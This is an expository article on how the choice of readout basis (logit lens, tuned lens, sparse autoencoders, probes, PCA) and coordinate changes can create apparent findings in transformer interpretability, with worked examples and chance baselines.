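# How the choice of readout basis can create apparent findings in neural network interpretability

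## What does it mean to read an activation in a chosen basis?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network has learned by examining the numbers inside it as well as its outputs. Those numbers come as long unlabelled lists. To interpret a list, a researcher compares it with a chosen set of patterns, such as one for each word in a vocabulary, and reports which ones match. That set is the readout basis. It limits what the researcher can find, and it can also produce a finding that would disappear with a different basis.

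### Activations, directions and the residual stream

Much of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Successive layers then modify the vector at each position, partly by using information from earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. In the largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, an activation has 1,600 numbers.

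Each layer in a transformer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by its unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 rows in GPT-2). Each row yields one score, called a logit, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Northeastern University's *Week 1* course page gives an example in which the model predicts "trumpet" after the text "Miles Davis plays the".

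Each row of the unembedding matrix is a direction in the same 1,600-dimensional space as the activation. A token's score is the inner product of its row and the activation, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The score is large when the activation is long and points in the same direction as the row. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea from tokens to concepts. Under this hypothesis, a concept such as refusal corresponds to some direction $v$, and the inner product $v \cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation $h$. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features that several interacting subspaces share.

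Take an activation with only two numbers, (3, 1). Read along the two axes, it scores 3 and 1. Turn the axes by 45 degrees and the same activation scores about 2.8 and −1.4. The activation has not changed, and someone who had attached a meaning to each axis would now tell a different story about it. The network itself gives little guidance on which axes to use. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. (Trained models turn out to be less indifferent than this theory implies: Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that individual coordinates do carry some special significance, and provisionally blamed the training algorithm.)

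### Four families of readout

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas et al., 2024) writes several popular readouts as one formula, $z = \sigma(x \cdot D)$, where $x$ is the activation, $D$ is a dictionary of directions, and $\sigma$ is a simple function, often the identity. The readouts differ mainly in where $D$ comes from.

Vocabulary lenses take their directions from the model's own vocabulary. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an activation from the middle of the network. In the Miles Davis example, the layers decode in order to "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". The logit lens fixes every direction in advance, without fitting anything to data. The tuned lens keeps the vocabulary but first passes the activation through a layer-specific map trained to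 reproduce the model's final output. The Jacobian lens instead uses the average first-order effect of a layer's activation on the final layer, estimated over a collection of text. Anthropic describes it as finding, for every word in the vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their directions. The researcher sets the dictionary size, commonly 16,000 to 65,000 latents for a small model, and how strongly to favour using few latents at a time. Training then adjusts the directions to rebuild the activations under that constraint. The standard version minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation, $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using more latents. A person or another language model names the latents afterwards, usually from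 the passages that activate each one most.

To build a probe, a researcher first picks a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, then collects labelled examples and fits a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The researcher chooses the property, the labels and the form of the classifier, so in a linear probe for a yes-or-no property, the data determine only one direction and a threshold.

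Principal component analysis chooses directions without using labels or a vocabulary. It picks them one at a time, each at right angles to the earlier ones and capturing as much of the remaining variance as possible. The directions therefore depend only on the set of activations under study, and whoever looks at the resulting plot supplies their meaning. The method is also one of the oldest of these tools. Barez and colleagues trace its use on language networks back to Elman, who in 1991 followed the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

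### How a readout can supply its own finding

A readout can contribute to its own results through its vocabulary, through its fitted parts, and through the number of directions a researcher searches.

The limits of a vocabulary are easiest to see in the logit lens. Its final step always distributes probability over the same 50,257 tokens, so even random noise gets a top token. The lens cannot directly show a concept that has no token of its own. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to steer models towards religion, gendered language and French, they could approximate the first two with tokens such as "holy" and "she", but they found no usable token for French and had to leave the logit lens out of that test. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) applied the logit lens to the weights of probes for importance. The top tokens at one layer included "aea",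 "agua" and ".cool", and no model, dataset or layer gave anything meaningful. A researcher using only the logit lens would have dismissed those directions as noise. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist had warned from the start that the lens shows only part of what is going on.

Readouts with fitted parts raise a different problem, because what they learn in training can appear in their results. A tuned lens trained to match the final output may show the final answer at a layer where the model has not yet reached it. Similarly, suppose an activation separately encodes that the current token is B and that the previous one was A. A flexible probe trained to detect "A followed by B" can succeed by combining the two facts itself, even if the network never does. Barez and colleagues cite a more extreme case, a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that one can match even a randomly initialised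 network to a chosen causal model if the mapping is complex enough.

Search is the oldest route to apparent findings. A layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and anyone who looks through enough of them will find some that seem meaningful. The usual method was to run a dataset through the network, rank the examples by how strongly they activated one neuron, and see what the top few had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues applied this method to random directions, each a random mixture of all the neurons in a layer, in networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs. The top images for a random direction looked as coherent as those for a single neuron, and the researchers concluded that there was "no distinction" between the two.

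Szegedy and colleagues had judged this by eye. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) instead scored each unit by how well the image regions that activated it overlapped with regions that people had labelled with 1,197 visual concepts. They counted the distinct concepts that at least one unit matched, then rotated the layer's axes at random, which loses no information. The count fell by 80%, so the claim of "no distinction" was too strong for vision networks. The comparison also helps explain how Szegedy and colleagues reached that claim, because some of the rotated directions still had convincing top images, and only the score over the whole dataset revealed that they matched the concepts poorly.

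In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a worse version of the problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. They took its final-layer activation for each of 624,712 sentences from four collections of text and looked at the ten sentences that scored highest on a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from any one of three collections would have supported a confident label, but the label would have been different for each. On questions from the website Quora, the neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. On novels, they described characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of somewhere.

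To find out how common this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top-ranked for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

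Random directions did as well as neurons. The last row implies that a researcher working alone would have reported a pattern in about a third of the purely random sets. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute part of this to overeager annotators and most of it to the geometry of BERT's activation space. The four collections occupy different regions of that space, and a linear classifier could separate them with high accuracy. Within each region, sentences on similar subjects sit close together. The sentences from one collection that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and to share a subject. The pattern is real, but it results from this local clustering and is little evidence of what the direction represents.

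Some directions did keep a meaning. For common words, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of the word and neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. The annotation study is small and covers one layer of one model, so its percentages are rough. Its advice to check any label on several datasets takes little effort to follow.

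### Four claims that need different evidence

Researchers usually report a finding from any of these readouts in a sentence like "the model represents refusal at this layer". That sentence can mean that information about refusal is present in the activation, that it is stored along this direction, that the model uses it, or that the model represents it in these terms.

The weakest claim is that information is present in an activation. It requires only that the readout recover the information from held-out activations better than a suitable control does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as an example. If activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An activation can contain information left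 over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

A researcher who says that the information lies along one direction has to rule out the others. Bhalla and colleagues used several readouts to push models towards simple topics such as yoga and coffee, then compared the directions of the edits. The edits from SAEs were nearly at right angles to those from the vocabulary lenses, even when both got the model to mention the topic, so neither can be called *the* yoga direction. They guess that the lenses pick up what the model is about to output, while SAEs and probes tend to pick up what it has already taken in.

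Saying that a model uses the information found in an activation is a causal claim, so testing it requires an intervention, which means changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes. High probe accuracy is weak evidence of use. The probes in the same experiments classified every training and test example correctly, yet changing the output through them took much larger edits than through the lenses. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had often learned accidental features of their training sentences. A successful intervention also supports only a limited conclusion. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues allow the conclusion that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is the refusal mechanism or that the effect would survive a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusal).

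The claim about terms depends most on the basis. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) illustrates this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer. One of the compiled networks contains a detector for the token A followed by the token B. In a basis that includes the detector's output, a plain sum of features fits the computation perfectly. In a basis that includes only the current and previous tokens, a plain sum explains about half the variance, and the fit becomes perfect only after one adds features for pairs of tokens. A researcher using the first basis would report that the network adds up evidence, while a researcher using the second would report that the same weights combine conditions. Researchers can look up every variable in a Tracr network, but they have no such list for a trained language model.

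## Which measurements change when the coordinates change?

Without such a list, a researcher works in whatever coordinates the trained network happens to use. Other coordinates would have worked equally well, and some common measurements would give different results in them.

Suppose a layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $A$, we can store $Ah$ in place of $h$ and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The layer still computes the same result, because $WA^{-1}Ah = Wh$. A layer that used to add a vector $u$ to the residual stream must now add $Au$, and because $Ah + Au = A(h + u)$, the stream always holds $A$ times its original value. Every matrix that reads the stream, including the unembedding matrix, gets the same factor $A^{-1}$, so every logit stays the same on every input. Elhage and colleagues give the argument in this general form, where $A$ can stretch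 and shear the space as well as rotate it.

### A two-dimensional example

The map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y, y)$ can change the angle between two-dimensional activation vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) start at right angles. The map leaves the first unchanged and sends the second to (1, 1), so the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.71. Someone who reads a cosine of 0 as "unrelated concepts" would report that the concepts are unrelated in the original network but related in the transformed one, even though both versions give identical outputs.

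Stretching an axis can also change the principal components. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 4 and 1, the first axis is the first principal component and accounts for 80% of the variance. Tripling the second coordinate raises its variance to 9, so the second axis becomes the first principal component and accounts for 69% of the variance.

A linear classifier can keep the same scores after either change if its weights are adjusted to match. With weights (2, 1), it gives the activation (3, 1) a score of 7. Tripling the second coordinate turns the activation into (3, 3), and the weights (2, 1/3) again give 7. The shear turns it into (4, 1), and the weights (2, −1) give 7. In general, the new weights are $A^{-\top}w$, the transposed inverse of $A$ times the old ones, and every example keeps its score. Linear weights can also separate concepts that are not at right angles. After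 the shear, the weights (1, −1) measure only the first concept, and the weights (0, 1) measure only the second. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of overlapping vectors for "cat" and "happy" that two probes separate perfectly.

The result depends on fitting the classifier without a penalty, but many probes are trained with a penalty on the squared size of their weights. Once the second coordinate is three times larger, it can make the same contribution with a third of the weight and a ninth of the penalty, so the trained probe will rely on that coordinate more than before.

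An intervention also has the same effect in both coordinate systems if the researcher specifies it completely. Adding $v$ to the old activation, for example, has the same effect as adding $Av$ to the new one. The instruction "remove the component along $v$" is incomplete because it depends on which directions are perpendicular, and a shear changes that. Removing the component along (1, 0) from (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). In the sheared network, the activation is (4, 1) and the direction is still (1, 0), so removing the component again leaves (0, 1). In the original coordinates, however, that result is (−1, 1), so the two edits will generally affect the output differently.

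Probes and steering vectors (vectors that a researcher adds to push the output somewhere) also part company. Both might start as (1, 0), but the shear leaves the steering vector at (1, 0) and turns the probe into (1, −1). Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers confuse the two because a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Comparing them by cosine, as Bhalla and colleagues did, makes sense only relative to a chosen geometry. Yao and colleagues also sort about twenty common measurements by the maps that leave them alone, and most of these entries come from their audit:

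| Measurement | Any invertible map | Rotation with uniform rescaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | same | same | same |
| Accuracy of an unpenalised linear classifier | same | same | same |
| Number of dimensions the data span | same | same | same |
| Cosines and angles | change | same | same |
| Principal components (turned with the data) and variance shares | change | same | same |
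| Norms and distances | change | change | same |
| Reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder | change | change | same |
| Sparsity of the activation's own coordinates | change | change | change |

### What real transformers rule out

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it, which removes much of the freedom to change coordinates. A common method, RMSNorm, in effect divides the activation by its length. It turns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Tripling the second coordinate before normalising gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.32, 0.95) instead. To undo the stretch, the next matrix would have to move the third vector while leaving the first two in place. No matrix can do this, because a matrix that leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) in place leaves every vector in place.

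Murphy and Brostow (2026) prove the general case in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. The only coordinate changes RMSNorm permits are rotations and reflections, with at most a uniform rescaling. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which permits one further kind of shear. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, therefore, no permitted coordinate change alters cosines or variance shares. Even so, directions at right angles are not necessarily unrelated.

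Coordinates can also be changed inside attention heads, which compare query and key vectors by their inner product. Multiplying all queries by a matrix and all keys by its transposed inverse preserves every inner product between them but can change the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens whose keys have similar directions. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that the method works, but they argue that cosines between keys cannot explain why.

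The choice of coordinates is less arbitrary for individual neurons, because each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers applies a nonlinear function to a single number. The simplest such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Murphy and Brostow show that, with ReLU, one can reorder the neurons and rescale each by a positive factor, but cannot mix them without changing the result.

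No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, yet some of them reach extreme values. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a bell curve. If features pointed in random directions, an activation's coordinates would resemble draws from a bell curve. The kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3. The researchers then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the heavy tails appeared only in the coordinates in which the layers computed.

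That result pointed to a possible cause in Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model with plain gradient descent instead, and its residual stream had no special axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its running averages in rotated coordinates, which nearly eliminated the extreme values. *S2D* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that the extreme magnitudes are mostly a by-product of optimisation. An interpretability researcher who finds one coordinate much larger than the rest should therefore suspect the training algorithm before looking for a concept.

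Single coordinates of the residual stream are slightly better to read than random directions, but far from the best choice available. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) took each coordinate of one model, found the single coordinate in another model that tracked it best, and checked the correlation on new sentences. Across 12 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was tiny, but the original axes did better in every pair. Similar gaps appeared when they matched coordinates to grammatical and word-meaning labels, and a rotation optimised for the match did much better than the original axes every time. Training seems to produce most of the effect, since the average gap across five sizes of the Pythia model grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014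 at the end.

### An inner product taken from the vocabulary

If ordinary right angles have no guaranteed meaning, one could choose a different inner product under which right angles are meaningful. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from the model's last step, which scores the final activation against each word's unembedding row $\gamma$. Multiplying every row by an invertible matrix $A$ and the activation by $A^{-\top}$ does not change the probabilities. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary inner product.

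Park and colleagues pick one by a requirement on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English versus French and male versus female qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A causal inner product puts the directions for any two such concepts at right angles. To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, and arrive at

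$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b.$$

This is the same as first rescaling the space so that the rows vary equally in every direction (whitening), then taking ordinary inner products. The result no longer depends on the starting coordinates, because any $A$ that changes $a$ and $b$ also changes the covariance in a way that compensates. Multiplying a direction between vocabulary rows by the formula's $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ also converts it into a steering vector.

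In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the directions for most pairs of 27 concepts were nearly at right angles, while those for related concepts, such as verb forms, formed clusters. For 26 of the concepts, the difference between the vectors for two words (such as "king" and "queen") lined up with the direction computed from the other word pairs much better than random differences did. Steering from male to female made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but hardly affected the choice between "king" and "King".

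The requirement leaves $d$ numbers in the geometry undetermined, one per dimension. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they had no principle for choosing them. Their work also covers only the final layer, while most interpretability research studies earlier layers.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, doubt that the right angles show anything. They reran the code from a follow-up study of concept hierarchies in Gemma-2B, but with categories made of random, unrelated objects. These categories looked just as orthogonal as the animal categories in the original. Joy and sadness did too, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. An untrained, random unembedding matrix gave the same result. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, two random directions are typically almost orthogonal, with a cosine of about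 0.02, and whitening pushes real word vectors towards the same near-orthogonality.

This objection also weakens the steering result, because at the final layer a steering vector's effect on the choice between "king" and "King" is an inner product of the kind that whitening makes small. The objection does not explain why different word pairs for one concept share a direction, so that evidence still holds. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product to study how languages and other concepts interact, and treats values near zero as a sign of separability. Given the result for random categories, only the larger values are very informative.

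Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept's direction from one language to another. In 17 models and four language pairs, they compared whitening with a fake version that kept the same set of variances but assigned them to random directions. Whitening beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and the fake version did so in 51.0%. Since neither helped much, the test counts more against this use of the causal inner product than against the idea itself. Ordinary cosines, however, do sometimes track meaning. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* offers an explanation from a simplified model of language, in which gradient descent tends to place independent concepts nearly at right angles even though the objective does not require it.

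### Comparing angles across models

Murphy and Brostow apply these arguments to the Jacobian lens, which gives every word a direction at each layer. A change of coordinates $M$ transforms those directions as it transforms a probe, by $M^{-\top}$. The effect of a given perturbation on a word's score therefore stays fixed, but the angle between two words' directions stays fixed only if $M$ acts on them as a rotation or reflection with uniform rescaling. Normalisation guarantees this in the language models they study, but not in a video network they also tested, which uses ReLU without this kind of normalisation. Each channel in that network can be rescaled separately, which changes the angles.

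With the angles well defined, they could test whether different language models arrange words similarly. For 1,456 words and 23 models from five families, they tabulated the cosines between word directions in each model and compared the tables with a score that is 1 for proportional tables and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average score across families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words gave 0.002, an easy baseline to beat. The unembedding rows alone scored 0.64, and the full lens still scored 0.57 when random weights replaced all the layers in between. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the vocabulary, and the trained layers add a smaller but real part.

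Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used it to map the directions of 300 other words from one model to the other. They steered the second model with each mapped direction and with that model's own direction for the same word, and compared the side effects on about 2,500 further words. In late layers, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best unrestricted linear map. Letting each model rescale its own axes raised the rotation's correlation to 0.77, so unequal stretching of the axes accounts for most of the difference.

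As a check that does not rely on normalisation, they also compared words by how their scores vary together over real activations. This is measured by $v_s^\top \Sigma_h v_t$, where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of the activations, and it is the same in any coordinates. Agreement across families reached 0.91, and fell to 0.58 without the Jacobian. The choice of coordinates therefore does not explain the similarity between models. The models are still far from identical, since when two models from different families each use their own directions, their side effects correlate at only about 0.44 to 0.51.

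### How good a match does chance give?

Even in fixed coordinates, a cosine needs a baseline, because a lens tries so many unembedding rows that some will match well by luck.

To draw a random direction in $d$ dimensions, one can take $d$ independent draws from a bell curve and rescale the result to length 1. Each coordinate then has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. No axis is special to such a vector, so its cosine with any fixed direction has the same spread. The probability that one cosine exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, and among $V$ random directions the expected number above $t$ is about $Ve^{-dt^2/2}$. Setting that number to one gives the best match to expect:

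$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln V}{d}}.$$

For $V = 128{,}000$ and $d = 4{,}096$, roughly the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the formula gives 0.076. (This approximation is slightly high, and a more exact calculation gives 0.070.) For the GPT-2 model with 1,600 dimensions, it gives 0.116. Vocabulary size has little effect, since doubling $V$ to 256,000 raises 0.076 only to 0.078.

Even pure noise gets a list of top tokens, and the scores on that list are nearly tied. The best match has a cosine of 0.076, and setting the expected number of matches to ten instead of one puts the tenth-best at 0.068. A cosine of 0.076 accounts for about 0.6% of the vector's squared length, so the top token can describe almost none of the activation.

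Real unembedding rows depart from these assumptions. Many resemble one another, such as the rows for a word with and without a capital letter. This makes the number of independent tries smaller than $V$, so a random vector's best match is slightly weaker than the formula predicts. Real activations can have much stronger matches than predicted, because both they and the rows are spread unevenly over the space. In the models for which Acharya and colleagues list the figures, the rows' variance in the widest direction is between 2,600 and 284,000 times that in the narrowest. If rows and activations both lay mostly within the same 400 of the 4,096 dimensions, the best match by chance would be about 0.24. But Acharya and colleagues also found that the activation directions separating concepts such as male and female lie mostly where the rows vary little, and such a direction will match tokens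 worse than a random vector does.

Rows also differ in length, and a lens ranks tokens by inner product, which grows with row length. If one of 128,000 otherwise equal rows were twice as long as the rest, it would rank first for about one random vector in 75, instead of one in 128,000. A usable chance level for a particular model has to come from scoring its own unembedding rows against random vectors with the same spread as its real activations.

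## What do the logit lens and the tuned lens add to what they read?

Vocabulary lenses can produce chance matches, and the logit lens's assumption about coordinates and the tuned lens's training also influence which tokens rank highest.

### Reading a layer as if it were the last

The final activation equals the activation at layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k).$$

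The logit lens leaves out the sum and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to $h_\ell$ alone:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

Turned into probabilities, these scores are the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The earliest layers decoded to nonsense or to words of roughly the right kind. Better guesses appeared by the middle layers, and later layers refined them. After "GPT-3, an aut", the top token was first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token was "million" and finally a comma, where the abstract has "billion".

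The input token almost never ranked first, even after the first layer. nostalgebraist took this to mean that GPT-2 converts its input into a prediction immediately, then qualified the idea after commenters suggested tracking the input token's rank. The input token often stayed within the top few hundred or few thousand of the 50,257 tokens.

The logit lens works only if the middle layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one. Applying the same rotation to the whole residual stream does no harm, but nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 and also rotates the vector at every layer. Its outputs would be identical to GPT-2's, but the lens would decode its middle layers to gibberish. Training makes such a model unlikely but does not rule it out. A layer adds to its input, so to rotate the vector $h$ by a matrix $R$ it would have to add $(R - I)h$.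 That generally takes large weights, which training usually penalises.

### Failures on later models

The logit lens worked less well on several models released after GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read. In a model that uses the same matrix to encode and decode tokens, any remnant of the input token's vector gives that token a high score. The input token could therefore rank first simply because later layers have not yet overwritten its vector, so the result may not mean that these models spend most of their depth repeating the input.

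Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias. They averaged its probabilities over a large sample of text and did the same for the model's final probabilities. They measured the gap between the two averages as KL divergence, which is the number of extra bits per token needed to encode text using one distribution when the other is correct. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the gap between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times larger than the other, was 0.0068 bits.

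A bias this large undermines the idea that each layer updates a belief about the next token. Suppose the lens gives "the" an average probability of 0.1% at layer 10, while the final layer gives it 4%. Anyone who knows these averages can predict, before seeing any text, that the probability will tend to rise, so that rise cannot be a response to the text.

Some of the lens's output does not depend on the activation. GPT-2's final step adds a fixed amount to each token's score. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a correlation of 0.66 between that amount and the logarithm of the token's frequency, so even a lens that nobody has fitted to text can favour common words. Removing the fixed amounts moved the target token's rank at the first layer from 43 to 910.

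Belrose and colleagues attribute part of the problem to drift, where the same information can be represented differently at different layers. They compared the covariance of activations, which describes the directions in which activations vary and by how much, between each pair of layers in Pythia 12B. Layer 4 introduced two coordinates with very high variance. Even with those removed, the covariance changed steadily with depth, and they found that it often changes sharply at the final layer. As a result, an unembedding matrix suited to the final layer can give a misleading readout of earlier layers.

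### A fitted correction

The tuned lens makes two repairs. Leaving out the later layers amounts to setting their contributions to zero, but those contributions may be far from zero on average, so the tuned lens adds a learned constant $b_\ell$. To correct for drift, it also multiplies the activation by a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

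Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer to minimise the average over many texts of

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p$ is the model's final distribution over tokens $v$ and $q$ is the lens's output. Belrose and colleagues started each map at the identity, so that the tuned lens began as a logit lens, and trained it on about 65 million tokens. Its target is the model's own output, mistakes included. The lens therefore gains nothing by learning facts about language that the model lacks.

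The fitted maps greatly reduced the bias and predicted the next token better than the logit lens across the models tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A map fitted to one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too. It worked less well the more the layers' covariances differed (rank correlation of −0.78), which supports the drift explanation.

Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed each one from the running model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered much to the lens but little to the model. This is good evidence that the lens was not using patterns that the model ignores, at least at that layer.

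They also used the sequence of predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a method that measured how far an activation lay from normal ones, without decoding it into words, did about as well, so the detector's success is little evidence that the decoded words are meaningful.

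### The average as a default

The loss also determines what the lens outputs when an activation contains no useful information. Take three equally common texts, after which a model makes these final predictions:

| | "York" | "dog" | "seven" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Text 2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Text 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

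Suppose that the activations at some early layer do not distinguish the three texts. The lens must then give the same output $q$ for all of them. Writing $\bar p$ for the average in the last row, its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p) + D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

Only $D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$ depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = \bar p$, so the best output is the average. The average's top token is "the", which was not the model's top prediction for any of the texts.

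Averaged over ordinary text, a good model's predictions are close to the token frequencies. A well-fitted lens at an uninformative layer will therefore rank tokens like "the" and the comma highest, whatever the activation is. When the activation is partly informative, the ideal output is the model's average prediction over all the texts consistent with that activation. This average also depends on the texts used to fit the lens, which is one reason lenses fitted on different languages can disagree.

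In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ did almost nothing in the first third of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they removed the constant $b_\ell$, the tuned lens gave nearly the same output as the logit lens. Its whole advantage in predicting the model's output at those depths came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text.

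When an activation does contain information, the tuned lens can find it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes a test of Gemma 4 E4B on sequences from a random process whose correct next-token probabilities are known. At early-to-middle layers, the tuned lens's predictions were closer to the correct probabilities than the model's final output was. The lens was trained to match the model's output, not the correct probabilities, so the activations must have contained a good prediction. But averaging may explain some of the improvement. If the final output equals the correct probabilities plus errors that vary from text to text, a lens that averages over similar texts will cancel some of the errors.

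### Do models guess frequent words first?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to argue that models start with statistical guesses and refine them as context accumulates. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the lens's top token at each layer of four models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top tokens, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those first-layer guesses had changed by the final layer.

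Gupta and colleagues reason that early layers have gathered little context, and that the best guess without context is a common word. This is true, but it also applies to the lens, because a lens that minimises its loss will output common words even for an activation that contains no guess.

The logit lens gave the opposite result, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. This is no better evidence of what the model is predicting. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent make up 98% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so a readout of noise will usually produce one of them.

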